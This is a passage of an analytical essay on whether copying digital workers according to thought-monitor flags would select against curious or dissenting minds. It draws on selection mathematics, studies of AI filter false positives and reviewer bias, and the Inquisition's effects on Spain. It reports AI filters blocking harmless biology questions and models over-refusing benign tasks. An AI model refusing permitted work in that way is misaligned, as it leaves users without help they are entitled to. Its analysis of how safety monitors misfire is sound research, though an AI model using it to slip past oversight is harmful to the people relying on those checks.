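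The mathematics also applies to training, in which developers alter one model instead of choosing among several. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives natural selection and common machine learning methods from the same equation. In a population, the change depends on how much the members vary. When a single model is trained, the slope of its performance and the geometry of its possible settings can play the same role. Training a model to avoid flags could therefore push it in the same direction as selection would. Unlike selection, which stops when every mind is alike, training can keep changing a model even when there are no others to choose from.

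### Where new curious minds would come from

If copies are exact, selection eventually removes the differences it acts on. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* reviews the classical result that, without mutation, average fitness rises until only the fittest of the original types remain. In the two-lineage example, the average flag rate falls from 1.25% to 0.5% and stays there. By then the company has lost its entire curious lineage and has 15 fewer flags a quarter among its 2,000 workers.

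Biological populations keep producing new variants, so a disfavoured type rarely vanishes for good. *Gametic selection favours polyandry and selfing* gives the usual approximation for the type's expected share as μ/s, where μ is the rate at which the type newly arises and s is the rate at which selection removes it. The approximation holds when selection is weak and new variants are rare.

For the curious lineage, s is about 1.5%. If one in 10,000 copies of the cautious version comes out curious, the curious share settles at 0.0001/0.015, or about 0.66%, which would be 13 workers out of 2,000. If one in 1,000 came out curious, the share would be ten times higher. If more than about 1.5% of cautious copies turned curious in each generation, and none turned back, curiosity would spread through the whole workforce despite the flags.

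Software can be copied without errors, in which case μ and the final share are both zero. Many digital minds would still change through experience, but this would start new curious lineages only if the company copied experienced workers. If it kept restoring the saved version, as Shulman suggested, the only curious workers would be those who had changed since the last reset, and their share would be about 0.01% instead of 0.66%.

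Present AI models have a more varied ancestry. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces the family trees of about 2 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Traits such as licence, language and task often pass unchanged from parent to child. When they do change, the common changes nearly all fit a consistent order. These traits aren't ways of thinking, but if changes in thinking had a direction too, a population might often produce cautious minds from curious ones and hardly ever the reverse. The formula would then need a separate rate for each direction.

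Variation doesn't always help the curious lineage, but it can also reverse the result when the cautious lineage is harder to copy reliably. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* describes "survival of the flattest", in which a moderately fit type beats a fitter one whose offspring often turn out badly. Experiments with viruses support the idea. Suppose 3% of the cautious version's copies came out unstable in every generation, and the company discarded them. The cautious lineage's growth factor would fall from 0.995 to about 0.965, below the curious lineage's 0.98, so the curious lineage would replace it despite collecting a few more flags.

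### What else would disappear with a flagged lineage

A company that copies whole minds can't keep a worker's skill at spotting contaminated samples and discard its odd hypotheses, unless it can move skills between minds. When a lineage declines, any trait found only in that lineage declines too, even if the trait had nothing to do with the flags.

Geneticists know this problem from organisms that don't mix their genes. When a favourable mutation spreads, the genes that happen to accompany it hitchhike. *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection* explains that sexual organisms may lose variation only near the mutation, because their chromosomes exchange pieces. In bacteria that don't exchange them, one spreading mutation may eliminate variation across entire chromosomes. Microbiologists call it periodic selection when one clone after another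 takes over a population this way, and each takeover wipes out most of the diversity that has built up since the last one.

The opposite process, background selection, is closer to what happens to the curious lineage: harmless variants vanish because they sit beside harmful ones. According to *Background selection in recombining genomes*, selection takes roughly 1/s generations to clear out harmful mutations that are already present. For the curious lineage that is about 66 generations, or 16 years of quarterly copying. If a curious worker developed a new way to spot contaminated samples, its descendants might use the method for that long before they dwindled. The method could then be lost unless someone had taught it to the cautious workers.

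Traits that both lineages share are safe. So are ideas that workers have written down, because others can use them even if the inventor's descendants are gone. The traits at risk are those that are hard to teach, such as judgment or a sense of what is worth trying, and those that nobody has noticed.

The winning lineage's faults spread with it. Suppose the cautious version habitually misreads one kind of instrument, which makes it 1% less productive. Its growth factor falls to about 0.985, which is still higher than the curious lineage's 0.98, so eventually almost every worker in the company will misread that kind of instrument. Because of the flags, the cautious version can outgrow the curious one despite any combination of faults that reduces its output by less than 1.5%.

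Harsher penalties don't always cause more of this damage. *A survey of methods and tools* notes that a mutation that kills its carrier at once has no effect on the diversity of the genes around it, because it never spreads far enough for its loss to remove them too. Similarly, if a single cautious worker turned curious and the company immediately stopped copying it, little would be lost except that worker's own experience. A mild penalty might let its lineage grow by luck for a while and acquire skills that would be lost when it declined. But much more would be lost if the company stopped copying a curious lineage that already made up half of the workforce.

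Occasional mixing might not solve the problem either. In simulations reported in *Beyond recombination*, organisms that reproduced sexually only once every hundred generations could lose diversity across the entire genome when one favourable mutation spread. If digital minds could combine their skills, they might have to do so fairly often to save the useful traits of a losing lineage. Hanson doubted that minds adapted to different tasks would be easy to merge.

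### How much of the uniformity would happen anyway?

Copying makes the members of a population more alike even when nobody selects for anything. In the simplest model, each new worker is a copy of a randomly chosen member of the last generation. If two lineages start out equally common, one eventually disappears by chance. This takes about 2,800 generations on average in a workforce of 2,000, and about 28 in a workforce of 20.

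A small workforce may therefore become uniform before a slight difference in flag rates has much effect. With 20 workers, flag rates of 2% for the curious lineage and 0.5% for the cautious one raise the cautious lineage's chance of taking over only from 50% to about 58%. With 200 workers the chance is about 95%, and with 2,000 a cautious takeover is practically certain. A weak bias against curiosity would be hard to see in one small team, but it would almost certainly lead the cautious lineage to take over a large industry that used the same rule.

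Pilgrim and colleagues designed their experiment to separate selection from chance. Besides the market that charged for tokens, they ran one that fined wrong answers and a neutral condition in which they replaced two random agents each round with copies of random parents. They ran each condition ten times, starting with 20 founding agents. After 25 rounds, an average of 6.7 founders still had descendants in the neutral condition, compared with 5.1 in the market that fined wrong answers and 1.3 in the market that charged for tokens.

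So random copying alone had eliminated about two thirds of the founding lineages. The token market replaced agents at nearly the same rate as the neutral condition, 1.99 a round, so its much greater uniformity came mainly from selection. In eight of its ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. The accuracy market replaced only 0.74 agents a round and still ended up with fewer lineages than the neutral condition, so selection reduced lineage diversity there too.

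The two markets differed most in what survived. The one that fined errors ended with 94% accuracy and prompts that told agents to double-check their calculations, while the one that charged for tokens ended with agents that were nearly always wrong. Both populations had become less diverse, and counting lineages alone wouldn't have shown which had learned to work carefully and which had gone silent. The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and no one flagged any thoughts.

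Flags change which version wins only when the curious version is more productive by less than 1.5%. If its lead is larger, it will win despite the flags. If the cautious version is already more productive, it will take over without any oversight, and flags will only make this happen sooner.

How often this happens depends on how much versions differ in productivity for other reasons. Suppose the company picks one curious version and one cautious version at random, and productivity follows the same bell curve for both kinds. If the standard deviation is 5% of average output, the flags lower the curious version's chance of having the higher growth factor from 50% to about 41%. If it is 1%, the chance falls to about 14%. Mild oversight would therefore matter most when candidates are about equally good, which is likely if the company has already selected all of them for performance. With the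 million-thought record, the curious version would need a lead of about 146%, so it would have practically no chance in either case.

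## Are curious and dissenting minds flagged more often?

All these calculations assume that the overseer flags curious minds more often than cautious ones. Evidence from AI filters and human reviewers makes this plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on thoughts. It is more plausible for curious minds than for dissenting ones, because an overseer looking for weapons has little reason to care what a mind thinks of its employer.

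### How curiosity could attract flags

A mind that examines more hypotheses gives the monitor more chances to flag it by mistake. If the monitor wrongly flags one hypothesis in 2,000, whoever thinks of it, a cautious worker that considers ten hypotheses in a quarter has about a 0.5% chance of being flagged, and a curious worker that considers forty has about a 2% chance. Those are the flag rates in the two-lineage example, even though the same error rate applies to both workers.

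This effect, called exposure, depends on how many different thoughts a mind has. If the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same thought, a worker that repeats one line of reasoning a thousand times risks being flagged only once, while a worker with a thousand new ideas risks it a thousand times. The company could remove the effect by counting flags per hypothesis instead of per worker.

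The detector's unfamiliarity with unusual thinking would be harder to correct for. A detector learns from examples, and most examples of harmless thinking will be ordinary, because most thinking is. If, in the company's examples, nearly everyone who questioned the textbook mechanism was planning to poison someone, the detector might learn to treat questioning the textbook as a bad sign.

Detectors of abusive language have made this kind of mistake. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews 2018 research by Dixon and colleagues, which showed that a word for a group of people can become a false sign of abuse if it appears too often in the abusive training examples. It also covers a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which detectors were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the problem came from the people who had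 labelled the training examples. People were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect. Overseers might similarly make fewer mistakes about the curious version if they knew how it usually thinks.

Making a detector more lenient may not stop it from wrongly flagging one group more often than another. According to *How AI Fails* (2025), a toxicity model wrongly flagged harmless posts in African American English more often than harmless posts in standard English at almost every threshold. This is only an analogy, since a dialect isn't a way of thinking, but a detector that wrongly flags unfamiliar wording could plausibly do the same with unfamiliar reasoning.

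### Most flags would be mistakes

Suppose one thought in 100,000 is dangerous, and the monitor flags 99% of the dangerous thoughts and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Out of ten million thoughts, it would flag 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. About 99% of its flags would be mistakes, even though it classifies 99.9% of all thoughts correctly.

Selecting against flags would then mostly select against whatever causes false alarms. A mind with twice as many dangerous thoughts as its colleagues would get only about 1% more flags, while one whose harmless thoughts looked suspicious twice as often would get nearly twice as many flags.

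This monitor would flag about a thousand of each worker's million thoughts a quarter, so the company couldn't stop copying a worker over a single flag. Suppose it instead copied whichever of two workers had fewer flags. If one worker had twice as many dangerous thoughts as the other, the company would choose the safer one only about 59% of the time, because the ten extra flags would be few compared with the random variation in false alarms. If the workers were equally safe but one set off 10% more false alarms because its thinking was slightly odd, the company would choose the other about 98% of the time. Both percentages assume that flags are independent.

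This depends on dangerous thoughts being rare. If one in a hundred were dangerous, about 91% of the same monitor's flags would be correct, and selection would mostly remove dangerous minds.

### Harmless requests that AI filters block

A thought monitor would have to separate dangerous material from harmless material that resembles it. Today's AI filters have to do the same, though they mostly check what users ask and what models answer. When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added filters that pass certain requests to a less capable model. It tuned them cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests. The filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but diverted most requests about biology and chemistry.

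Users soon complained, and NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected screenshots in which the system blocked or flagged questions about metamorphosis, mitochondria and the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. These are anecdotes, and asking about caterpillars doesn't suggest an unusual mind. The filter reacted to the subject of the question, so an incurious biology student would have had more trouble than a very curious historian. It would disadvantage curious minds only if they turned to the blocked subjects more often than other minds did.

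Researchers also test models on requests that look dangerous, many of which are harmless. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code. Rewriting them as requests for explanations of the same subject removed the refusal in 263 cases. A thought monitor that made the same distinction might ignore a digital chemist wondering why a compound is poisonous but flag one planning how to make it.

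There is weak evidence that open-ended tasks cause more false alarms. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave older models harmless tasks such as judging whether a text was offensive. Several refused more often when the instructions didn't force an answer, and one version of Llama 2 refused 74% of the time. But letting a model decline will probably produce more refusals whether or not the task is open-ended.

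Some AI safety tools flag text about certain groups of people more often than text about others. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran sentences from web pages through four filters that developers use to clean training text, and three guardrails, which are models that label requests or answers unsafe. Meta's guardrail flagged 38% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Alibaba's flagged 68% and 44%, respectively. These rates are high partly because the comparison included only sentences that at least one of the filters had already flagged.

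The guardrails may have been reacting to sexual words rather than to the mention of transgender people. One of the filters, a simple list of sexual words, caught 77% of the sentences about transgender people and 49% of the others. If the guardrails were reacting to those words, this is another example of the blunt vocabulary problem.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested this kind of explanation by comparing statements about different groups with matched wording. Before matching, one model wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. After matching, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points, and most of the remaining mistakes involved slurs that members of the group use among themselves. A gap between curious and cautious minds might also shrink if their wording were matched.

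The same study found that the models often flagged people who quoted hateful language to oppose it, whichever group the language was about. This mistake probably matters more for thoughts, because a mind has to consider a dangerous idea before it can reject it. A monitor with this weakness would flag a chemist who notices that a compound could be turned into a poison and decides not to make it.

Human judges would have overruled most of the guardrails' decisions. Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to go through 500 sentences, and they would have kept 91.3% of the content that the guardrails flagged. This isn't an ordinary false-alarm rate, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. (The students also judged whether to keep each text, which isn't quite the same as judging whether it was safe.)

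The audit includes one result about dissent. Alibaba's guardrail labelled some sentences unsafe that none of the four filters had flagged, and 22.8% of those labels were for politically sensitive topics. A developer who includes such a category intends to detect political content. Meta's guardrail labelled sentences from the same unflagged set unsafe mostly because of intellectual property and privacy, and the two guardrails agreed only weakly overall. A dissenting lineage might therefore do much worse under one overseer than under another.

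### How human reviewers treat novelty

Scientific reviewers look for merit rather than danger, but they also have to judge ideas that don't fit what they know. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 proposals on endocrine disease. Each of 142 evaluators scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them. A librarian gave each proposal standard subject keywords, and the team measured its novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

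A straight-line estimate put the most novel proposal about 2.7 points below the least novel, or roughly one standard deviation. But scores actually rose with novelty at first, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. If overseers behave similarly, mild curiosity might be safe or even welcome, and selection would remove only the strangest minds.

The team randomly assigned reviewers to proposals but couldn't randomise how novel the proposals were. To estimate how scores varied with novelty, they used the 689 of 2,130 scores given to proposals from inside the university, for which they could control for the author's publication record as well as the proposal's topic and length. They couldn't rule out that very novel ideas really are worse on average.

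Choosing reviewers with more expertise might not have helped. Evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own field, perhaps because they saw more of the faults, but they penalised novelty about equally whether or not they knew the field well. Boudreau and colleagues add that averaging more opinions can't correct a bias that evaluators share. A panel of overseers also wouldn't protect curious workers if every member found the same thoughts suspicious.

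Novel work can also take longer to be recognized. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) studied 1,056,936 articles published in 2001. They called an article novel if it cited journals that no earlier article had cited together, and highly novel if it scored in the top 1% of its field on this measure. Highly novel articles had 40% higher odds than comparable ones of being among the most cited 1% over 14 years, but they were less likely to be in that group during the first three. They also appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited. Better-known journals may have been less willing to publish them, or their authors may have submitted them elsewhere.

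A company that decides on copies every quarter might therefore judge its curious workers too early and underestimate their productivity. Their lineage would then get fewer copies even if the company ignored flags completely. Much of the evidence about human reviewers concerns this kind of mistake, in which novel work looks less valuable than it is. The curious lineage could lose copies both this way and through flags.

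Studies of research funders suggest the same, though they measure the novelty of applicants' past work rather than of their proposals. *Does it pay to do novel science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2019) found that scientists with a novel record were more likely to apply to a leading Swiss programme, but got lower ratings and were less likely to be funded. A working paper by Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new study of the European Research Council* (2022), found a similar penalty at the European Union's main funder of basic research, even for applicants whose earlier work included highly successful papers. According to Science|Business, the researchers inferred an applicant's novelty from unusual combinations of journals in earlier papers and assumed that the new proposal would be similar.

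In the published version of *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) report that unsuccessful applicants cut back on highly novel work afterwards. They cautiously interpret this as scientists learning that novelty isn't rewarded, which would be closer to self-censorship than to selection.

Journals seem to treat novelty better. For *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022), Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues obtained the review files of about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals, including rejected manuscripts. The average acceptance rate was 32%. Editors accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional. A manuscript could score highly on both measures, because the study measured novelty by a manuscript's most unusual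 combinations of references and conventionality by a typical combination. So an unusual idea did best in otherwise familiar work, although the journal *Cell* preferred less conventional manuscripts.

The difference may arise because a finished paper has results that can persuade a sceptical reviewer, a possibility Teplitskiy and colleagues discuss. A grant proposal has much less evidence to offer, and a passing thought has even less. A thought monitor would often see an odd hypothesis before the mind had found any evidence for it or had a chance to drop it.

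### How curious minds might avoid flags

A thought monitor does have an advantage over a filter that checks only requests, because it may reveal why a mind is asking. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes biology researchers whom the company cut off although it could not establish whether they meant harm. One wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus. The proposal could have been legitimate, but the researchers had also tried to hide where they were or what they were doing. A monitor that could read their thoughts might have settled the question. It might also have recognised that a chemist was thinking about a poison only to avoid making one.

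Detectors also improve. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing this would stop many legitimate users. By August the company had rewritten the filter's rules and retrained the filter, and in its own tests the number of biology requests passed to the less capable model fell by about 85%. If a similar change cut both lineages' flag rates by 85%, the curious lineage would need to be only about 0.23% more productive to keep pace, instead of 1.5%.

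But the improvement might not help all lineages equally. Anthropic's update mainly helped with everyday questions about health and education. It still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and the company said the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. If better rules cut the cautious lineage's flag rate by 85% and left the curious lineage's at 2%, total false alarms would fall, but the gap between the lineages would grow from 1.5 to about 1.9 percentage points.

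Much dissent would not trigger a monitor built to detect thoughts about weapons. A worker could think its manager was a fool, or that chemists had misunderstood a reaction for fifty years, without thinking about anything like a weapon. Such thoughts would be at risk of being flagged if the monitor had a political category or if the owner feared a revolt. They might also be at risk if the monitor had learned to treat disagreement itself as suspicious.

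A monitor could also flag incurious minds for starting harmful work without realizing it. Suppose a customer orders an ingredient for a nerve agent under an innocent name. The cautious version follows the manual and starts planning the synthesis, while the curious version wonders why anyone would want the ingredient and stops. The monitor would be right to flag the cautious version. But correct flags are so rare in the base-rate example that such cases wouldn't change the totals much.

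A more serious possibility is that caution causes false alarms. A careful worker may check every step for ways it could hurt someone, and so often think about poisonings and explosions. If the monitor can't distinguish worrying about an accident from planning one, it will flag this worker more often than a colleague that never considers the risks. Selection might then favour minds that are careless about safety, whether or not it also selected against curiosity.

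### How strong the link would have to be

For flags to make a population less curious, more curious minds must have higher flag rates on average, and the extra flags must lose them more copies than their work gains them. This can happen even when curiosity and flags are very weakly correlated. In the two-lineage example, with equal numbers of each kind, the correlation between being curious and getting a flag in a given quarter is about 0.07, where 1 would mean that the overseer flagged every curious worker and no cautious ones. That correlation is enough to reduce the curious share to 18% after 100 generations.

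A small study would probably miss this difference. Among a hundred workers of each kind, the overseer would flag about two curious workers in a quarter and either one cautious worker or, more often, none, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The difference would start to show with several hundred of each, but researchers would still need to check whether the curious workers were thinking about riskier subjects only because of their assigned projects.

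Nobody appears to have measured whether monitors flag the thoughts of curious or dissenting minds more often. Someone would have to score minds for curiosity separately, then count how often a monitor flagged their harmless thoughts. The filter studies compare texts by subject, wording or the people they mention, and the review studies compare proposals, papers and scientists' records. Dissent would have to be measured separately from curiosity, since a mind can disagree with its overseer about almost everything and still never have an unusual idea about chemistry.

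## Did persecuting doubters make human populations more conformist?

No one has tested what happens when flags decide which minds get copied, but churches and governments have persecuted people for their beliefs for centuries. In the 1860s some British scientists argued that this persecution had worked like animal breeding and left Europeans duller and more obedient. They were probably wrong about the breeding, because the persecutors removed too few people. Recent studies of Spain and Italy suggest that persecution changed what people learned, wrote and believed, but mainly by affecting people who were never put on trial.

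### Galton and Darwin on the Inquisition

The Spanish Inquisition, a tribunal of the Spanish Crown, prosecuted departures from Catholic doctrine from 1478 to 1834. The scientist Francis Galton claimed in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that it had "drained" Spain of free-thinkers at a rate of 1,000 a year for three centuries, executing about 100 and imprisoning 900 each year. By his count, it burned 32,000 people, burned effigies of 17,000 more, and sentenced 291,000 to imprisonment or other penalties. He concluded that the Spanish breed had deteriorated, but his only evidence was his low opinion of the "superstitious, unintelligent" Spaniards of his day.

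Galton thought the Church had damaged Europe twice. In the Middle Ages, he believed, most gentle and studious people joined the clergy, which forbade them to have children. The Church then persecuted people who were fearless and wanted the truth. *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, by the statistician Karl Pearson, quotes Galton as saying that this left "the servile, the indifferent and again the stupid" to breed later generations. The argument about flagged minds is nearly the same, but with copies in place of children.

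According to a note by Darwin in *The Descent of Man*, the geologist Charles Lyell had already suggested in 1868 that the Inquisition lowered intelligence in Europe through selection. Darwin, who was Galton's cousin, repeated the claim in the second edition (1874), writing that Spain lost some of its best men, "those who doubted and questioned, and without doubting there can be no progress", at a rate of a thousand a year. The figure matches Galton's, and Darwin cites the same pages of Galton's book. But Darwin says these men "were eliminated", while Galton had counted nine tenths of them as prisoners, who might have had children before their imprisonment or after their release.

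Darwin was also less sure than Galton. He called the harm incalculable but thought other influences had offset it, perhaps to a large extent, since Europe had progressed faster than ever. Earlier in the same chapter, he says that great philosophers and scientists help mankind far more by their works than by having many children, and that species advance through slight differences among many individuals rather than through rare exceptional ones. If so, burning a few brilliant doubters would have deprived Spain of their books but hardly changed what later Spaniards inherited.

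Galton's contemporaries also raised objections. Darwin mentions in a note that the clergyman F. W. Farrar had argued the other side in *Fraser's Magazine* in 1870, but he doesn't give Farrar's reasons. The Spectator's *Hereditary Genius*, a review of Galton's book, criticized him for assuming the point in dispute. Almost everyone accepted that children inherit some qualities from their parents, but they disagreed about which ones. Galton would have had to show that a tendency to doubt was one of them.

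Gökyigit (1994), in *The Reception of Francis Galton's Hereditary Genius in the Victorian Periodical Press*, describes another objection, from a reviewer in the monthly *Catholic World*, who argued that even if great men always had able parents, this wouldn't prove that they had inherited their genius. Galton's account of Spain doesn't prove inheritance either. Spain persecuted free-thinkers and later declined, but the persecution might have contributed to the decline without changing what anyone inherited, or might have had little to do with it.

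Galton founded eugenics, the movement to improve human populations by influencing who has children. In 1865, *Hereditary Talent and Character* claimed that breeders could control mental qualities as well as physical ones, and Galton saw the Inquisition as an example of breeding in the wrong direction. Governments later used eugenics to justify sterilising people by force. This history is a good reason to distrust Galton's rankings of people and nations, but it doesn't settle whether the Inquisition had a selective effect.

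Pearson thought that critics could refute Galton's charge only by denying that original thinking has any value or by proving that it isn't hereditary. He overlooked the possibility that the Inquisition removed too few original thinkers to make a difference, even if original thinking is both valuable and hereditary.

### How much could the Inquisition have changed what people inherited?

The breeder's equation gives a rough answer:

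R = h² × S

The selection differential, S, is how much the average parent differs from the average member of the population. The heritability, h², is the fraction of that difference that parents pass on to their children. R is the resulting change in the population's average after one generation.

To calculate S, we need to know how many people the Inquisition removed. Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021), in *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution*, assembled records of 67,521 trials. Many other records are lost, so they estimated the number of missing trials from each tribunal's usual activity and the activity across tribunals in each year. Their estimate was 135,967 trials in total over 356 years, or about 380 a year. Galton's figure was more than twice as high.

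Suppose Spain had eight million people, a generation lasted 30 years, and the heritability of doubt was 0.4. Suppose also that the accused were two standard deviations more doubting than average and that none of them had children. The Inquisition would then have removed 11,400 people per generation, or 0.14% of the population. This would have lowered average doubt by 0.0029 standard deviations among the people who remained, and by about 0.0011 among their children. After twelve generations, the total change would have been about 0.014 standard deviations, equivalent to a fifth of a point on an IQ test.

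All four inputs are assumptions, but they would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. The change would be about 0.003 standard deviations per generation if either children inherited doubt perfectly or the Inquisition had removed a thousand people a year, as Galton believed. If the inquisitors had found exactly the 0.14% of Spaniards who doubted most, the change would still be less than 0.002. Selection might affect the number of extreme doubters more than the average level of doubt, but people more than three standard deviations above average in doubt would be only about 4% rarer after all twelve generations.

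The assumptions also favour Galton. According to Drelichman and colleagues, penalties ranged from mild admonishments to burning, so many of the accused must have gone on to have children. Up to a tenth of the accused were clergy, whom the Church already forbade to marry. Others were tried for witchcraft or for secretly practising Judaism, and a family that kept a forbidden faith for generations may have been more devout than its neighbours. The Inquisition also funded itself with fines and confiscated property, which gave it a reason to look for heretics among the rich.

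A national average could hide stronger selection in some places. Suppose a town of a thousand people held one trial a year in three of every four years. With the other assumptions unchanged, the town's average would shift by about 0.02 standard deviations per generation and about 0.2 over the whole period. That total is large enough to matter, but the shift would be that large only if nobody moved in from elsewhere and all the accused were childless.

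Trial records also leave out people who fled or were expelled. The Inquisition was the driving force behind the 1609 expulsion of the moriscos, Spain's converts from Islam. The expulsion could have changed the population much more than the trials did, but the authorities chose the moriscos because of their background, not because they were unusually inclined to doubt.

### The same calculation for copied minds

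Suppose a company stops copying 5% of its digital workers, who are also two standard deviations more doubting than average. With exact copying the heritability is 1, so average doubt falls by about 0.105 standard deviations, roughly 90 times as much as in a generation of the Inquisition. Most of the difference comes from removing 5% instead of 0.14%, while exact inheritance contributes a factor of 2.5. To lower average doubt as much in one generation, a human persecution would have had to prevent about the most doubting seventh of the population from having children.

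The overseer in this example would have to be extremely accurate, because even the most doubting 5% of a population average only about 2.06 standard deviations above the mean if doubt follows a bell curve. If the overseer made more mistakes, and the flagged workers were only half a standard deviation more doubting than average, the shift would be about 0.026 standard deviations.

Even the milder flag rates of 2% and 0.5% shift average curiosity by about 0.0076 standard deviations in the first generation, nearly seven times as much as the Inquisition's trials did in Spain. The company also copies its workers 120 times in the 30 years of one human generation. By the growth formula, the curious share falls from 50% to 14% in that time. Measured in the original standard deviation, this is more than 600 times the shift in Spain.

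The reasons Galton's argument fails for Spain don't apply to the company. The Inquisition tried few people each year, and Spain's population took decades to replace itself. A company can inspect every worker and replace most of them within months. But a company that makes exact copies eventually runs out of doubters to remove, whereas human parents mix their genes, so two fairly obedient people can have a child who doubts much more than either of them.

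### What persecution did to Spanish towns

Even if selection did little, persecution could still have changed Spain by frightening people who were never tried. Drelichman and colleagues compared Spanish municipalities to see whether those with more persecution differ today. They measured persecution as the share of years with surviving records in which the Inquisition tried at least one local person. They preferred this to counting trials because they thought a few visible examples had more effect than widespread punishment. They quote Francisco Peña, who wrote in a guide for inquisitors that a main purpose of trials and executions was to "put fear into others".

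Reliable income figures don't exist for most Spanish municipalities, so the researchers estimated income from how brightly each place was lit at night. In places with no recorded trials, median annual income was €19,450 per person. Where the Inquisition had been active in more than three years out of four, it was below €18,000. After accounting for population, geography and other differences, they estimated that Spain's national production would be 4.1% higher if the Inquisition had never existed.

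In places with trials in half of all years, the share of residents with secondary or higher education was also 2.7 percentage points lower than in similar places with no trials. The national average was 47.5%. The researchers suggest that people had less reason to study or think for themselves because the Inquisition was particularly suspicious of the educated.

They also used surveys in which more than 26,000 Spaniards said whether people in general can be trusted. Where persecution was one standard deviation higher, trust was 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations lower. The effect is small, and they had trust data for fewer than 15% of municipalities. A plausible reason for it is that trials began with secret denunciations and most of the evidence came from relatives and acquaintances, so it was risky to speak freely to the people one knew best.

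None of these results measures conformity directly. Church attendance is the closest measure, because the Inquisition existed to enforce Catholic belief, and attendance was higher where there had been more persecution. But this is one of the less secure findings. When the researchers controlled for early wealth in a smaller sample, the estimated effect on attendance fell by about half and was only weakly significant. The effect was stronger when they compared closely matched towns.

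They controlled for wealth because the Inquisition may have chosen places that were already different. No municipal income data exist from before the Inquisition, so the researchers used early hospitals as a sign of wealth. Towns and civic groups had paid for most of these hospitals in the early 1500s. Across 710 Castilian municipalities, persecution was five times as intense where there was a hospital, which suggests that the Inquisition went to richer places that later became poorer. Controlling for hospitals reduced the estimated effect of persecution on income by about a third. The researchers also found fewer prominent religious figures before 1480 in places that later had more persecution, so the Inquisition probably didn't choose towns for their piety.

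A second objection is that neighbouring towns resemble each other for many reasons, so researchers who treat them as independent will be too confident in their results. After correcting for this, the results for income, attendance and trust stayed strong, but the education result became weaker at most of the distances tested. Critics also object that such studies connect events centuries apart without showing what happened in between. Drelichman and colleagues respond with evidence about the Carlists, an ultra-conservative religious movement that fought the Spanish government between 1833 and 1876. In the three regions they examined, places that had suffered more persecution had more Carlist organisations and supporters.

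The Carlists show that people can conform to one authority while defying another. They held firmly to the Inquisition's religion but rebelled against the reigning monarch, who they thought had no right to the throne. An overseer that selects for its own opinions might likewise end up with minds that resist the next overseer.

Drelichman and colleagues say they can't establish strict causation, and they note that some historians think the Inquisition had only a limited effect on intellectual and social life. Still, fear explains their results much better than selection does. Their estimate of total trials works out to about 16 per municipality over three and a half centuries, which would have removed very few people but could still have been enough to frighten everyone else.

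### What censorship did to Italian scholars

Censorship can redirect people even if it leaves writers alone. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) studied the Index, the Catholic Church's list of forbidden books. They collected the names of scholars at Italian universities and academies from 1400 to 1750, counted each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues, and checked whether the Church had censored any of them. Among scholars who published, the Italian median fell from 93 publications in 1470–1539 to 27 in 1680–1749, counting later editions, while the British median rose from 77 to 137.

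Some censored authors came to no harm. The poet John Barclay, who had satirised the Jesuits, appeared on the Index in 1608, but the Pope later invited him to Rome, where he lived until he died. Bernardino Ciaffoni had been dead for 17 years when the Church banned his work. The bans instead harmed later readers, who could no longer easily get the books.

Blasutto and de la Croix built a model to estimate how large this loss was. In each generation, authors read books left by the previous one, some compliant with Church teaching and some non-conformist. They keep the best idea they find of each kind and combine it with new ideas of their own. Each author can then offer a printer one compliant book and one non-conformist book. The printer compares their quality and price, chooses one, and goes on printing that kind.

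The Church makes a fraction β of non-conformist books unavailable. The next generation then has fewer of them to learn from, so its own non-conformist books tend to be worse and more printers choose compliant ones. If r is the number of non-conformist authors for every compliant one, the model's main equation can be rewritten as:

r in the next generation = (1 − β) × r²

With two lineages, the ratio between them changes by a fixed factor in each generation. Here the ratio is squared before that factor is applied, because a common type of book gives the next generation more good ideas to build on. Without censorship, non-conformist books therefore take over if they start above 50% and die out if they start below it. When β is 18%, the rate that Blasutto and de la Croix estimated for Italy, the threshold rises to about 55%. They estimated that 52% of authors were non-conformist in 1470–1539,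 before the Church began censoring. Since 52% lies between the two thresholds, moderate censorship was enough to make the non-conformist share shrink instead of grow.

| Period | Non-conformist share with 18% censorship | Non-conformist share without censorship |
|---|---|---|
| 1470–1539 | 52% | 52% |
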